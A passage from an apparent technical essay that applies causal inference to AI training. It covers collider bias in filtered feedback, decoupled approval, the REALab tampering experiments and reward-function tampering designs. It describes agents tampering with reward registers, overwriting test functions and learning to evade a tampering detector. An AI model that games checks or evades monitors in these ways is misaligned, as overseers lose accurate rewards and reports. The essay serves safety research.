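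Adjusting for length can still partly help when length sways raters. If their error rates depend only on length, the rates are the same for answers of equal length, and comparing those answers' ratings puts them in the right order as long as Youden's J is positive. But we cannot tell from the ratings how much of the extra approval for long answers is deserved. In the table, all of it is deserved in the first column and none of it in the second.

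Song and colleagues identified the features to adjust for using high-scoring reasoning steps that people had labelled by hand as mathematically wrong. The gains reported above therefore come from adjustment combined with trusted labels.

One of CausalRM's main tests covers only the first case. Yang and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the answers that people had preferred and 20% of those they had rejected, then trained reward models on the result. They added the phrase after people had made their choices, so it could not have swayed them. On test data with the phrase added at random, a standard reward model agreed with people's preferences 11.4 points less often than one trained and tested on unaltered data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. On ordinary dialogue, the researchers score the reward model by its agreement with human preferences, so copying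 the raters' mistakes would raise its score. The maths results are better evidence, because the researchers check the final answers against known solutions.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* suggests randomly assigned templates, which fix an answer's format independently of its content, as another source of data. It proposes them as an instrument, a variable that affects people's preferences only through the quality of the answer. But a template that changes only the format could affect ratings only through the format, not through quality. If format makes no difference to the true reward, showing raters the same content in several templates would still measure how much format sways them, without anyone having to establish which answers are good.

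## When does selecting or losing feedback create collider bias?

Training can go wrong when some ratings or outputs are missing from the data, even if every rating is accurate. Developers keep the outputs that score well, many users leave without giving feedback, and monitors remove suspicious episodes. The cases that remain can show an association that doesn't exist in the full set.

*A structural approach to selection bias* traces many such biases in medicine to a single structure. The analysis conditions on a common effect of two variables: one is the exposure or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. In one example, researchers follow people with HIV to see whether antiretroviral treatment prevents AIDS. Suppose that the treatment has no effect. Its side effects lead some patients to drop out, and so does severe immunosuppression, which makes patients too ill to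 attend:

treatment → dropout ← immunosuppression → AIDS

Dropout is a collider, and we condition on it when we analyze only the patients who remain. Treated patients who stayed despite the side effects are less likely to have severe immunosuppression than untreated patients who stayed. They therefore develop AIDS less often, and a useless treatment appears to work. Randomizing the treatment does not prevent this, because patients drop out after assignment.

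### Keeping only high-scoring outputs

In rejection sampling, a common training method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, developers generate many outputs, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the language model on them. An output's score depends on its quality and on the reward model's error, so the score is a collider:

quality → score ← error

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The score is their sum, and the developers keep every output that scores at least 1.

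| Quality | Error | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The four rows are equally likely. Before selection, half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones contain an error. Among the kept outputs, half of the good ones and all of the bad ones contain an error.

The filter raises the share of good outputs from a half to two thirds, but it raises the share with an error by the same amount. If the error is a bonus for a confident tone, the fine-tuned model will become more confident as well as better. Tone and quality are unrelated in the full set, but someone who studied only the kept outputs would conclude that confident outputs tend to be worse, because only half of them are good, while all of the others are.

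Collecting more outputs doesn't change this pattern, but a more accurate filter weakens it. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on different sets of 5,000 sampled programs. Training on programs that passed a strict new set of tests improved the model's chance of solving a problem within five or ten attempts, but its first-attempt success fell. Training on programs that the tests identified as incorrect hurt performance more.

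### The winner's curse needs no collider

Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs for a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. If all n are equally good, the winner is the output with the largest error, so its score overstates its quality. This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. It requires no collider, because quality doesn't vary and so can't be associated with anything. Arbuzov (2026) also distinguishes the two in *Decision System Engineering*, attributing the winner's curse to taking a maximum and Berkson's paradox, the classic case of collider bias, to applying a threshold to a sum.

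If the outputs differ in quality, best-of-n produces both effects. Let V be the variance of the scoring error and λ the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. For normally distributed and independent quality and error, Arbuzov gives the average overstatement as

√(V(1 − λ)) · m_n

where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, about 1.54 for n = 10. If quality and error both have a variance of 1, then λ is 0.5 and the overstatement is about 1.09. The winner's true quality is also 1.09 above average, so selection has helped, but only half as much as the score suggests. The collider effect appears when someone compares winners across many prompts. Under the same assumptions, quality and error have a correlation of about −0.49 among the winners, although they are uncorrelated among all outputs.

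In simulations of randomised experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the winner's curse shrinks as the sample grows or as the gap between the best options widens. For language models, scoring each output several times is equivalent to using a larger sample, but it helps only if the errors are independent each time. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 cancel those biases about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

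Generating more outputs has the opposite effect. It increases both m_n and the chance that the batch contains an output the scorer badly overrates. If the scorer badly overrates one output in 1,000, a batch of 10 has about a 1% chance of containing such an output, while a batch of 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

Some errors do little or no harm under this kind of selection. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the winner unchanged. Under the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), independent noise slows the rise in true reward but never reverses it. True reward eventually fell in that paper's experiments, so this kind of noise can't fully explain the decline.

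*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) suggests that the error depends on the true value. In its example, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only middling outputs have noisy scores, so extremely high scores come almost entirely from middling outputs. The average score rises linearly with quality. That is enough to rank actions correctly by their average scores, but not enough for best-of-n, which compares single scores.

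### When users do not reply

Suppose an assistant can answer in a brief or a chatty style, and each style satisfies half of its users. With the brief style, half of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With the chatty style, half of the satisfied users leave one, but only a tenth of the dissatisfied users do, perhaps because people hesitate to criticise a friendly assistant.

| Per 100 users | Brief | Chatty |
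|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 50 | 50 |
| Satisfied users who reply | 25 | 25 |
| Dissatisfied users who reply | 25 | 5 |
| Approval among replies | 50% | 83% |

An agent trained on these replies would learn to be chatty, although its users would be no happier. Unlike the ratings of people whom an answer has misled, every reply here is correct. The bias comes from two arrows that make replying a collider:

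style → reply ← satisfaction

The observed odds of approval equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of satisfied users' reply rate to dissatisfied users' reply rate. This ratio is 1 for the brief style and 5 for the chatty one. Halving everyone's reply rate would not change the ratio or the observed approval rate.

If style did not affect replying and the ratio were 5 for both styles, both would show 83% approval. These figures would be too high, but the comparison would be correct. If one style were really better, the estimated difference would be wrong. With true satisfaction rates of 60% and 40%, observed approval would be 88% and 77%, so the ranking would hold but the gap would shrink from 20 points to 11. In a summary of research on causal diagrams, Hernán similarly notes that the collider account describes selection bias when the exposure has no effect, but that selection bias can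 arise without a collider when the exposure does have an effect.

Scoring silence as zero doesn't solve the problem. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the brief style averages 0 per user and the chatty style 0.2. No scores are missing now, but the error in the zeros depends on the style, which makes it differential measurement error.

Confounding can look like collider bias but has a different remedy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, consider users who write their own prompts and then rate the answers. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. Expertise is a common cause of what the users see and what they prefer. Assigning prompts at random removes this confounding, but users could still decide whether to rate an answer after seeing it.

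Dissatisfied users may be more likely to reply than satisfied ones. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system with 34% approval among replies and an estimated true quality of 83%, though that estimate depends on a correction for missing replies. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, note a similar risk in preference data, where annotators are more likely to see some responses than others and annotations may be missing for reasons related to their content.

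### Discarding episodes that a monitor flags

Developers sometimes run a monitor during training and discard the episodes it flags as tampering. Suppose an agent tampers in 20 of 100 episodes, and tampering is equally common in episodes with clear and unclear logs. The monitor flags tampering only when the log is clear.

| | Clear log | Unclear log |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 75 | 25 |
| Episodes with tampering | 15 | 5 |
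| Episodes kept | 60 | 25 |
| Kept episodes with tampering | 0 | 5 |

The flag is a common effect of tampering and the clarity of the log. In the kept data, tampering seems to occur in only 6% of episodes and only when the log is unclear. Someone who used this data to study tampering or train a better monitor would have no examples of tampering with a clear log.

Discarding episodes can also affect what the agent learns. *Steering RL Training*, a post on LessWrong, describes a small model that could overwrite the function that tested its code. An episode counted as a hack only if the solution failed the real tests and passed the model's own. Even when the researchers discarded every such episode, the trained model hacked 0.9% of the time. Penalising those episodes instead brought the rate close to zero.

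The post reports that attempts to overwrite the function alongside a correct solution persisted and grew. A collider is a plausible explanation. Overwriting the function and solving the problem incorrectly both make an episode more likely to be discarded, so attempts occur with correct solutions more often among kept episodes than overall. Kept episodes that combine the two earn full reward. In later experiments with longer training, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) still saw hacking when they discarded the episodes that an imperfect monitor flagged (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*).

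Filtering fine-tuning data can have a similar limit. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed all the hacks, and trained models on the rest without that prompt. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in two models that had hacked often before training. A commenter suggested that the filter removed problems where the model readily hacked, leaving those where it considered a hack but did not carry it out. However, the researchers chose from ten attempts per problem, which kept many hack-prone problems in the data, so losing such problems may explain only part of the result.

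### When weighting works

Inverse-probability weighting uses each remaining case to represent similar cases that are missing. In an example from *A structural approach to selection bias*, three of four untreated women of similar age and immune status drop out. The remaining woman had an estimated 1 in 4 chance of staying, so the analysis counts her four times.

The same method can repair user feedback if replying depends only on something the developers record. Suppose an assistant handles 100 coding requests and 100 writing requests:

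| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80% | 40% |
| Users who reply | 50% | 10% |
| Replies | 50 | 10 |
| Approving replies | 40 | 4 |
| Weight per reply | 2 | 10 |

The unweighted approval rate is 44 out of 60, or 73%. With the weights, it is (40 × 2 + 4 × 10) out of 200, or 60%, which is correct. This assumes that within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to reply.

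Comparing replies within each topic would also work here, but this method fails if the action affects the recorded variable. For example, a chatty style and frustration may both lengthen conversations. Comparing conversations of equal length would then condition on another collider. *A structural approach to selection bias* shows that weighting avoids this problem because it uses such variables only to calculate the chance of selection.

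Weighting also requires every type of case to have some chance of selection. A filter that always rejects low scores, or always discards flagged episodes, violates this condition. If the filter removes every output with a score of 0, no remaining case can be weighted to represent those outputs.

### When replying depends on satisfaction

In the chatty-style example, the correct weights are 2 for satisfied users and 10 for dissatisfied ones. The 25 approvals then represent 50 users and the 5 disapprovals represent another 50, so estimated satisfaction is 50%. But the developers cannot calculate these weights, because they don't know how many of the 70 silent users were satisfied. They know only that 30% of users replied, and using that rate to weight every reply equally leaves approval at 83%.

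More replies would not help either, because the same counts would arise if 83% of users were satisfied and everyone had a 30% chance of replying. Without further assumptions, true satisfaction with the chatty style could be anywhere from 25% to 95%, depending on how many of the silent users were satisfied. For the brief style, the range is 25% to 75%, so we cannot tell from the data which style is better. When the data cannot determine the answer, Frauen and colleagues recommend methods that report such ranges or show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

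Morandi and Viswanathan measured how badly weighting can fail. They took 10,232 answers, treated GPT-4's ratings as the truth, and simulated users who replied to only some of the answers. True quality, based on GPT-4's ratings, was 62.5%.

| Highest reply ratio, dissatisfied to satisfied | Error of the plain average | Error after weighting by topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 18.0 points | 11.8 points |
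| 10 | 36.3 points | 24.6 points |
| 30 | 43.0 points | 31.2 points |

Weighting was nearly exact when replies depended only on the topic, but not when they also depended on satisfaction. At a maximum ratio of 10, Morandi and Viswanathan reduced the error to 7.7 points by adding rough prior estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users reply, though the 95% interval was wide, from 37.6% to 72.0%. The estimates also suited the simulation well because they centred the satisfied users' reply rate on 7%, the average of the range the simulation drew from. When satisfaction did not affect replies, the same estimates produced an error of 12.5 points.

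### Finding out about the missing cases

A more direct remedy is to contact a random sample of the users who did not reply. Of the 70 silent users of the chatty style, 25 were satisfied, so if the developers reached 14 of them, they would expect about 5 to be satisfied. Scaling this up to all 70 gives 25 satisfied users, and adding the 25 who had already approved gives an estimate of 50%. If answering the follow-up depends on satisfaction, the original problem returns on a smaller scale, unless nearly everyone in the sample answers. The estimate also assumes that users still feel as they did at the time. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking estimates against a small set of interactions that people have judged for quality. This doesn't require users to answer, but the developers have to trust the judges.

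Sometimes later events reveal what the missing feedback would have been. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) use the next state to fill in rewards that may be missing because of their own value. For instance, a patient whose symptoms worsen may skip a questionnaire, while the hospital still records later test results.

Applied to the chatty assistant, the method could use whether people return the next day. Suppose that, among users who replied, 80% of the satisfied and 30% of the dissatisfied return, and that 55% of all users return. If q is the share of satisfied users, then

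0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.55

and q is 0.5, the correct answer. The developers never need to know how satisfaction affects replying.

This works only if returning is related to satisfaction and, among equally satisfied users, unrelated to replying. Keen users might return and reply more often. If the true return rates were still 80% and 30% but those among repliers were 90% and 40%, the estimate would fall to 30%. The method also requires every kind of user to have some chance of replying. Wei and colleagues report better results than with existing methods on simulated data and hospital records of sepsis patients.

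Developers who filter outputs themselves can correct the bias more easily, because they already have the missing cases. They could store a random tenth of the rejected outputs and count each one ten times when they study how errors relate to quality. These weights are exact because the developers set the chance of selection. Storing flagged episodes would likewise keep detected tampering in the data. The developers would still have to check a random sample of unflagged episodes by some trusted method to estimate how much tampering the monitor misses.

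Whether to use discarded episodes in training is less clear. Putting them back with their original rewards would reinforce tampering, so the usual alternative is to penalise them. In *Steering RL Training*, penalties prevented hacking more reliably than discarding did, but at equal monitor accuracy they reduced coding performance slightly more. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports the opposite for its own method, in which replacing the rewards of rejected steps with large penalties was less effective than discarding those steps.

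## Can blinding the evaluation stop an agent from gaining by tampering?

Penalising or discarding tampered episodes works only if a monitor can recognise them. Blinding, an older protection used in clinical trials, requires no detection. An assessor who doesn't know which treatment a patient received can't let it bias the score. In the graph of the multiple sclerosis trial, blinding removes the arrow from the treatment to the neurologist's knowledge. A blinded neurologist may still be careless or lenient, but has no reason to be more lenient with one group.

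Blinding patients and their doctors also guards against what trial researchers call performance bias. Patients who know that they are on the new drug may look after themselves differently, which changes the disease as well as its record. Only detection bias, the term for an assessor's error, corresponds to a fault in the reward channel.

### How much blinding matters in trials

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each type of assessor in each trial, they calculated an odds ratio by dividing the odds of failure with the new treatment by the odds in the control group. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% lower on average, so the treatments looked better to them than to blinded assessors.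 The 95% interval ran from 4% to 57%, and individual trials varied widely, some in the opposite direction.

The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups. The error is differential because it was larger in the treatment groups. Reclassifying just 3% of patients would have removed the bias in the median trial, and reclassifying two of 140 would have removed it in the multiple sclerosis trial.

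Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) reached a different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, known as the MetaBLIND study. They compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. For blinding of the people who assessed subjective outcomes, the ratio between the two sets of odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.18. On average, they found no sign that unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits.

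Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two assessments of largely the same patients, which leaves little room for confounding, but few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which can differ in other ways. For example, trials run under everyday clinical conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would hide any exaggeration in unblinded trials. Some trials may also lose their blinding partway through. However, Moustgaard and colleagues expected confounding by other flaws in trial methods to make blinding look more important, so confounding does not easily explain their result.

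Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled earlier studies that made comparisons within trials and between trials. The within-trial comparisons gave a ratio of 0.86, which they rated as moderate-certainty evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits. The between-trial comparisons gave 0.82, but with low certainty. The within-trial evidence tests the arrow that blinding removes more directly, and it suggests that this arrow often affects results, though the size of the effect is hard to predict for any one trial.

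An average across trials also poorly predicts what would happen in training, because training reinforces whatever actions a biased score favours. Preventing bias therefore matters at least as much for rewards as for trials, especially if *Blinding in Clinical Trials* is right that no analysis can reliably correct it afterwards.

### Taking one action and scoring another

Blinding hides information about the treatment from the assessor, but an agent that can edit files or influence its user may still affect the evaluation. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent can corrupt its feedback, and they try to ensure that it gains nothing by doing so.

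The method replaces rewards with approval, an evaluator's judgement of how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. Because approval already accounts for the future, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. One safe way to collect approval would be for the agent to propose each action and wait for a score before carrying it out. Even a proposal to tamper would get an uncorrupted score, because the tampering would not have happened yet. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

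Decoupled approval avoids the wait by separating the action that the agent takes from the action that the evaluator scores:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action k, called the query, from the same policy.
3. The evaluator gives an approval score, δ(s, k), for taking action k in state s.
4. Action a has meanwhile moved the world to a new state s′, in which something may corrupt the score before the agent receives it.
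5. The learning algorithm uses the received score to make k more or less likely in future.

Ordinary approval training is the same procedure with k equal to a.

### Why an equal corruption cancels

Uesato and colleagues assume that the corruption adds a fixed amount c_s in each state s, whatever the query. After action a, the agent therefore receives δ(s, k) + c_s′. A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies this score by ∇ log π(k | s), the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make k more likely. The average update is

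E[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The corruption term splits into a product of two averages because c_s′ depends on a, and the agent drew k independently of a. The second of those averages is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ_k π(k | s) · ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so a push that is equally strong for every action cancels out. Only the first term remains, which is the update that uncorrupted approval would give. In ordinary training, the corruption depends on the same action that the algorithm reinforces, so its term doesn't split and the corruption stays in the update.

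Suppose an agent can work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives. In ordinary training, work earns 1 and tampering earns 10. With decoupling, an agent that tampers half the time receives these scores:

| Action taken | Score when the query is "work" | Score when the query is "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
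| Average | 6 | 5 |

Both averages are too high by 5, but the gap between them is the true gap of 1. As a causal graph, the method looks like this:

query → approval → observed score ← corruption ← action taken

Unlike blinding, decoupling keeps the arrow from the action taken to the corruption. But training compares queried actions, and no arrow runs from the query to the corruption. The error is therefore nondifferential with respect to the action being scored, so it cancels as a shared false-positive rate does. This epidemiological interpretation is based on comparing definitions.

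The result holds for average scores, but tampering still makes individual scores noisier. In the example, scores for either query vary by 10 points depending on what the agent happened to do, so reducing the standard error of the estimated gap to 0.5 would take about 200 scores per query.

Uesato and colleagues also apply decoupling to Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They found that independent draws were not enough here, and that the agent could still end up tampering. The graph suggests why. The running estimates combine scores from many versions of the policy, and the policy at any moment is a common cause of the query and the action:

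query ← current policy → action taken → corruption

While the policy favours tampering, most scores are inflated and most queries are about tampering, so most of the inflation goes into the estimate for tampering. Dividing the size of each update by the probability of its query, the same idea as inverse-probability weighting, corrects this by giving every action's estimate an equal expected share of the inflation.

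### The REALab experiment

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world built for studying tampering. Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel the agent cannot touch, but REALab stores feedback in registers, which are physical objects in the world. The main type is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them along one axis is the stored number. The agent corrupts the next score if it pushes one block, and every later score as well if it pushes the other.

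In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point each and could stand on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points. They measured each trained agent over 5,000 episodes and averaged the results over two training runs. An episode's return is its total true reward.

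| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with incorruptible rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

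The reference agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental collisions. The policy-gradient agent with decoupling tampered no more often than that.

Much of the improvement over standard training came from approval, not decoupling. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to seek out a register, and the approval agents tampered only when they came across one on their way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering by a further 12 to 14 percentage points, well beyond the variation between training runs, which was under 3 points for these agents. The policy-gradient agent's gain in return, from 13.4 to 13.7, is too small to mean much.

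The evaluator in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. It was not set up to penalise tampering, so the result doesn't depend on anyone noticing the tampering. But the network could judge every action accurately, which a person would find hard.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise tampering and penalised the standard agent whenever the detector fired. The detector worked well on agents that had not trained against it, but the agent that had eventually learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. The researchers recommend combining the penalty with decoupling, so that the penalty discourages the tampering a detector catches and decoupling avoids rewarding the rest.

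### Corruption that depends on the query

The proof requires tampering to raise every score equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong an assumption for many real settings, and it does not hold exactly even in REALab. The earlier example shows which departures matter. Let q be the share of the time that the agent tampers:

| Effect of tampering on the score | Average for "work" | Average for "tamper" | What training favours |
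|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to any score | 1 + 10q | 10q | Work |
| Replaces any score with 10 | 1 + 9q | 10q | Work, unless q is 1 |
| Adds 10 only when the query is "tamper" | 1 | 10q | Tampering, if q is above 0.1 |

The second row resembles o3's edit to the checking function. The corruption treats all queries alike, even though it is not a fixed addition, so it shrinks the gap to 1 − q without reversing it. If the edit were permanent, every later score would be the same, so the agent would gain nothing from having made it but would also learn nothing more.

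The third row is a more dangerous case, in which tampering raises the scores of queries about tampering. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. Decoupling still helps, because the agent gets the inflated score only when it happens to tamper and ask about tampering in the same step. If the agent tampers 5% of the time, the query "tamper" scores 0.5 on average and training discourages tampering. At 20%, it scores 2 on average and training reinforces tampering. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee may be possible when self-aggrandising actions are rare enough. As with the phrases that triggered a faulty verifier, the outcome then depends on how often the model does the wrong thing before training.

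### Judging an action that nobody has taken

A blinded neurologist examines a patient after the treatment has had time to work, but in decoupled approval the evaluator scores an action that the agent usually hasn't taken, so the evaluator has to predict its consequences. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this makes approval harder to give, and their proof assumes that the evaluator knows the environment well enough to give it accurately.

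If the evaluator predicts badly, the approval score δ differs from the true reward even without tampering. These errors vary with the query because some harmful actions look more sensible than others, and decoupling does not cancel them. *MONA* (2025), which cites decoupled approval and aims to reduce multi-step reward hacking, also relies on approval from an evaluator who looks further ahead than the agent does.

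A coding agent's queries might be commands. An evaluator who read a command to replace the checking function could reject it without running it. But few people can tell whether a long program works by reading it, so developers use tests. They could run and score the queried program in a separate copy of the environment, but the program could then tamper with the checker in that copy, and the corruption would again depend on the query. To prevent this, the developers would have to keep the checker out of the program's reach, as OWE-Bench does.

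### Answers that reveal themselves

A chatbot's answer poses a more basic problem, because the evaluator has to read it to score it. Decoupling can cancel the effect of something else the assistant did, such as putting the user in a generous mood, if that effect raises all scores equally. But when the answer being scored contains a persuasive argument, the query itself influences the evaluator, and decoupling cannot remove that influence.

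Hiding where an answer came from doesn't solve this either. Wen and colleagues' raters did not know which answers came from the model after RLHF, but its wrong answers still misled them more often than those from before RLHF. The model could still influence the raters through the content of its answers, because blinding removed only the path through their knowledge of the source.

A version of this problem arises in trials when the outcome reveals the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which assessors had clearly become unblinded, for example because X-rays showed ceramic material that only the experimental treatment used. Researchers can sometimes hide such clues. Karanicolas and colleagues digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to conceal the type of implant, and surgeons still rated quality as reliably as before.

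Developers could similarly remove an answer's self-praise or rewrite it in a standard style before anyone grades it. This would help if style sways raters but doesn't affect the true reward. It would help less against made-up evidence, which can remain after the style changes. If the designers care about tone, it would also hide part of the outcome.

Some outcomes cannot be rated blind because the person rating them knows what treatment they received. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviews 52 trials, half of which relied mainly on patients' own questionnaires. Patients in talking therapy generally know that they are receiving it, just as users who rate their own conversations know what the assistant told them. All 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding, but five did not explain how they maintained it. A developer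 who describes a grader as blinded should likewise say exactly what the grader sees, including any comments in which the agent assesses its own work.

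## Can the agent's objective leave out its influence on the measurement?

Blinding and decoupled approval change how an evaluator's scores reach the training algorithm. Another approach leaves the agent able to tamper but changes what it maximises, so that altering the reward channel no longer counts as a gain. The causal graph still has an arrow from the action to the channel, but the designers leave that influence out of the objective.

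Everitt, Hutter and colleagues work through several such designs in a gridworld, a simulated world of squares. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, so the true reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The observed reward depends on two settings:

R = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

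Each setting is either +1 or −1 and flips whenever the agent steps on its square. The settings start reversed, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. A user stands on the agent's direct route and corrects both settings if the agent passes, but the agent can walk around the user.

An ordinary agent gets the most reward by changing both settings to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area. With one rock and one diamond there, it receives 2 at every step, while the true reward is 0. The table shows the best policy under each objective.

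| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Each outcome's score under the settings in force at the time | Changes both settings to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, planning for later changes | Future outcomes' scores under today's settings, knowing that later settings will guide its later actions | Avoids the user and the settings, and gathers rocks |
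| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | The same scores, but planning as if today's settings will guide all its later actions | Passes the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | The expected true reward, given what the user has communicated | Goes straight to the user, if it knows the user is reliable, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | Outcomes' scores under the settings that a safe policy would have led to | Gathers diamonds |

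### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Let Θ_t be the reward function in force at step t, and S_t the state. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps. An agent using current-reward-function optimisation, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code, instead maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). Stepping on a setting changes later reward functions but not Θ_k, so it does not raise the score this agent maximises.

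The agent repeats this calculation at every step with the current function, so its objective can change partway through. It might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. The two versions of the design differ in whether the agent accounts for such changes when it plans.

Suppose the agent scores outcomes by today's reward function but foresees that changing the function would change its later actions. Today's settings wrongly reward rocks, and if the agent passes the user, it will later gather diamonds instead. The agent therefore walks around the user to keep the faulty settings. Its objective still includes one tampering path: action → later reward function → later actions → state → score under today's function.

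The version that ignores later changes plans as if it will keep gathering rocks whatever happens to the settings. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it takes the direct route. The user then corrects the settings, and the agent starts gathering diamonds. This success depends on where the user stands. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

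Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest choosing between the versions based on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning may already ignore later changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, another standard algorithm, may plan for them.

### Three assumptions, and how they fail

If three assumptions hold, the planning version's only reason to influence the reward function is to preserve it. One is that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if others can inspect the function, because the agent could then gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

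The reward function must also be *uninformative* about how the world works. If the user's reaction to a changed setting would reveal something useful, such as where more rocks are, the agent would have a reason to change the setting just to see the reaction. The version that ignores later changes doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never observe later reward functions.

Finally, the reward must be *state-based*, meaning that the score for a future step can depend on the state at that step but not on the reward function in force at the time. A safeguard that subtracted points whenever the reward code changed would break this requirement and give the agent a reason to block the designers' own corrections.

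### Learning what the user intended

In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent can influence the corrections but not the intended function. If the corrections satisfy versions of the same three assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence them is to make them more informative. That is usually welcome, but it could also lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

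The design also needs a model of how the user's messages depend on what the user intends. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this model from its data, and the designers have to supply it. They often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally. A message the agent has corrupted may not fit that assumption, and an agent with the wrong model may trust a bad message or ignore a good one. The Bayesian agent in a corrupt reward process had the same weakness.

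The counterfactual design replaces this model with a prediction of what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent then scores its actual behaviour with that predicted function. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that this policy would have led to correct settings. Stepping on a setting now does not change that prediction.

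However, the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the agent blocks a doorway with rocks, and the user responds by penalising blocked doorways. Under the safe policy, the agent would never have blocked the doorway and the user would never have added the penalty, so the real agent ignores the penalty. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the agent ignores possible changes to the learning process when it plans. The agent then has no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it causes trouble.

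### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

None of this prevents input tampering, which leaves the reward function unchanged. In another version of the gridworld, the agent and its reward function see only four nearby squares. Visiting a certain square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and going to the goal area.

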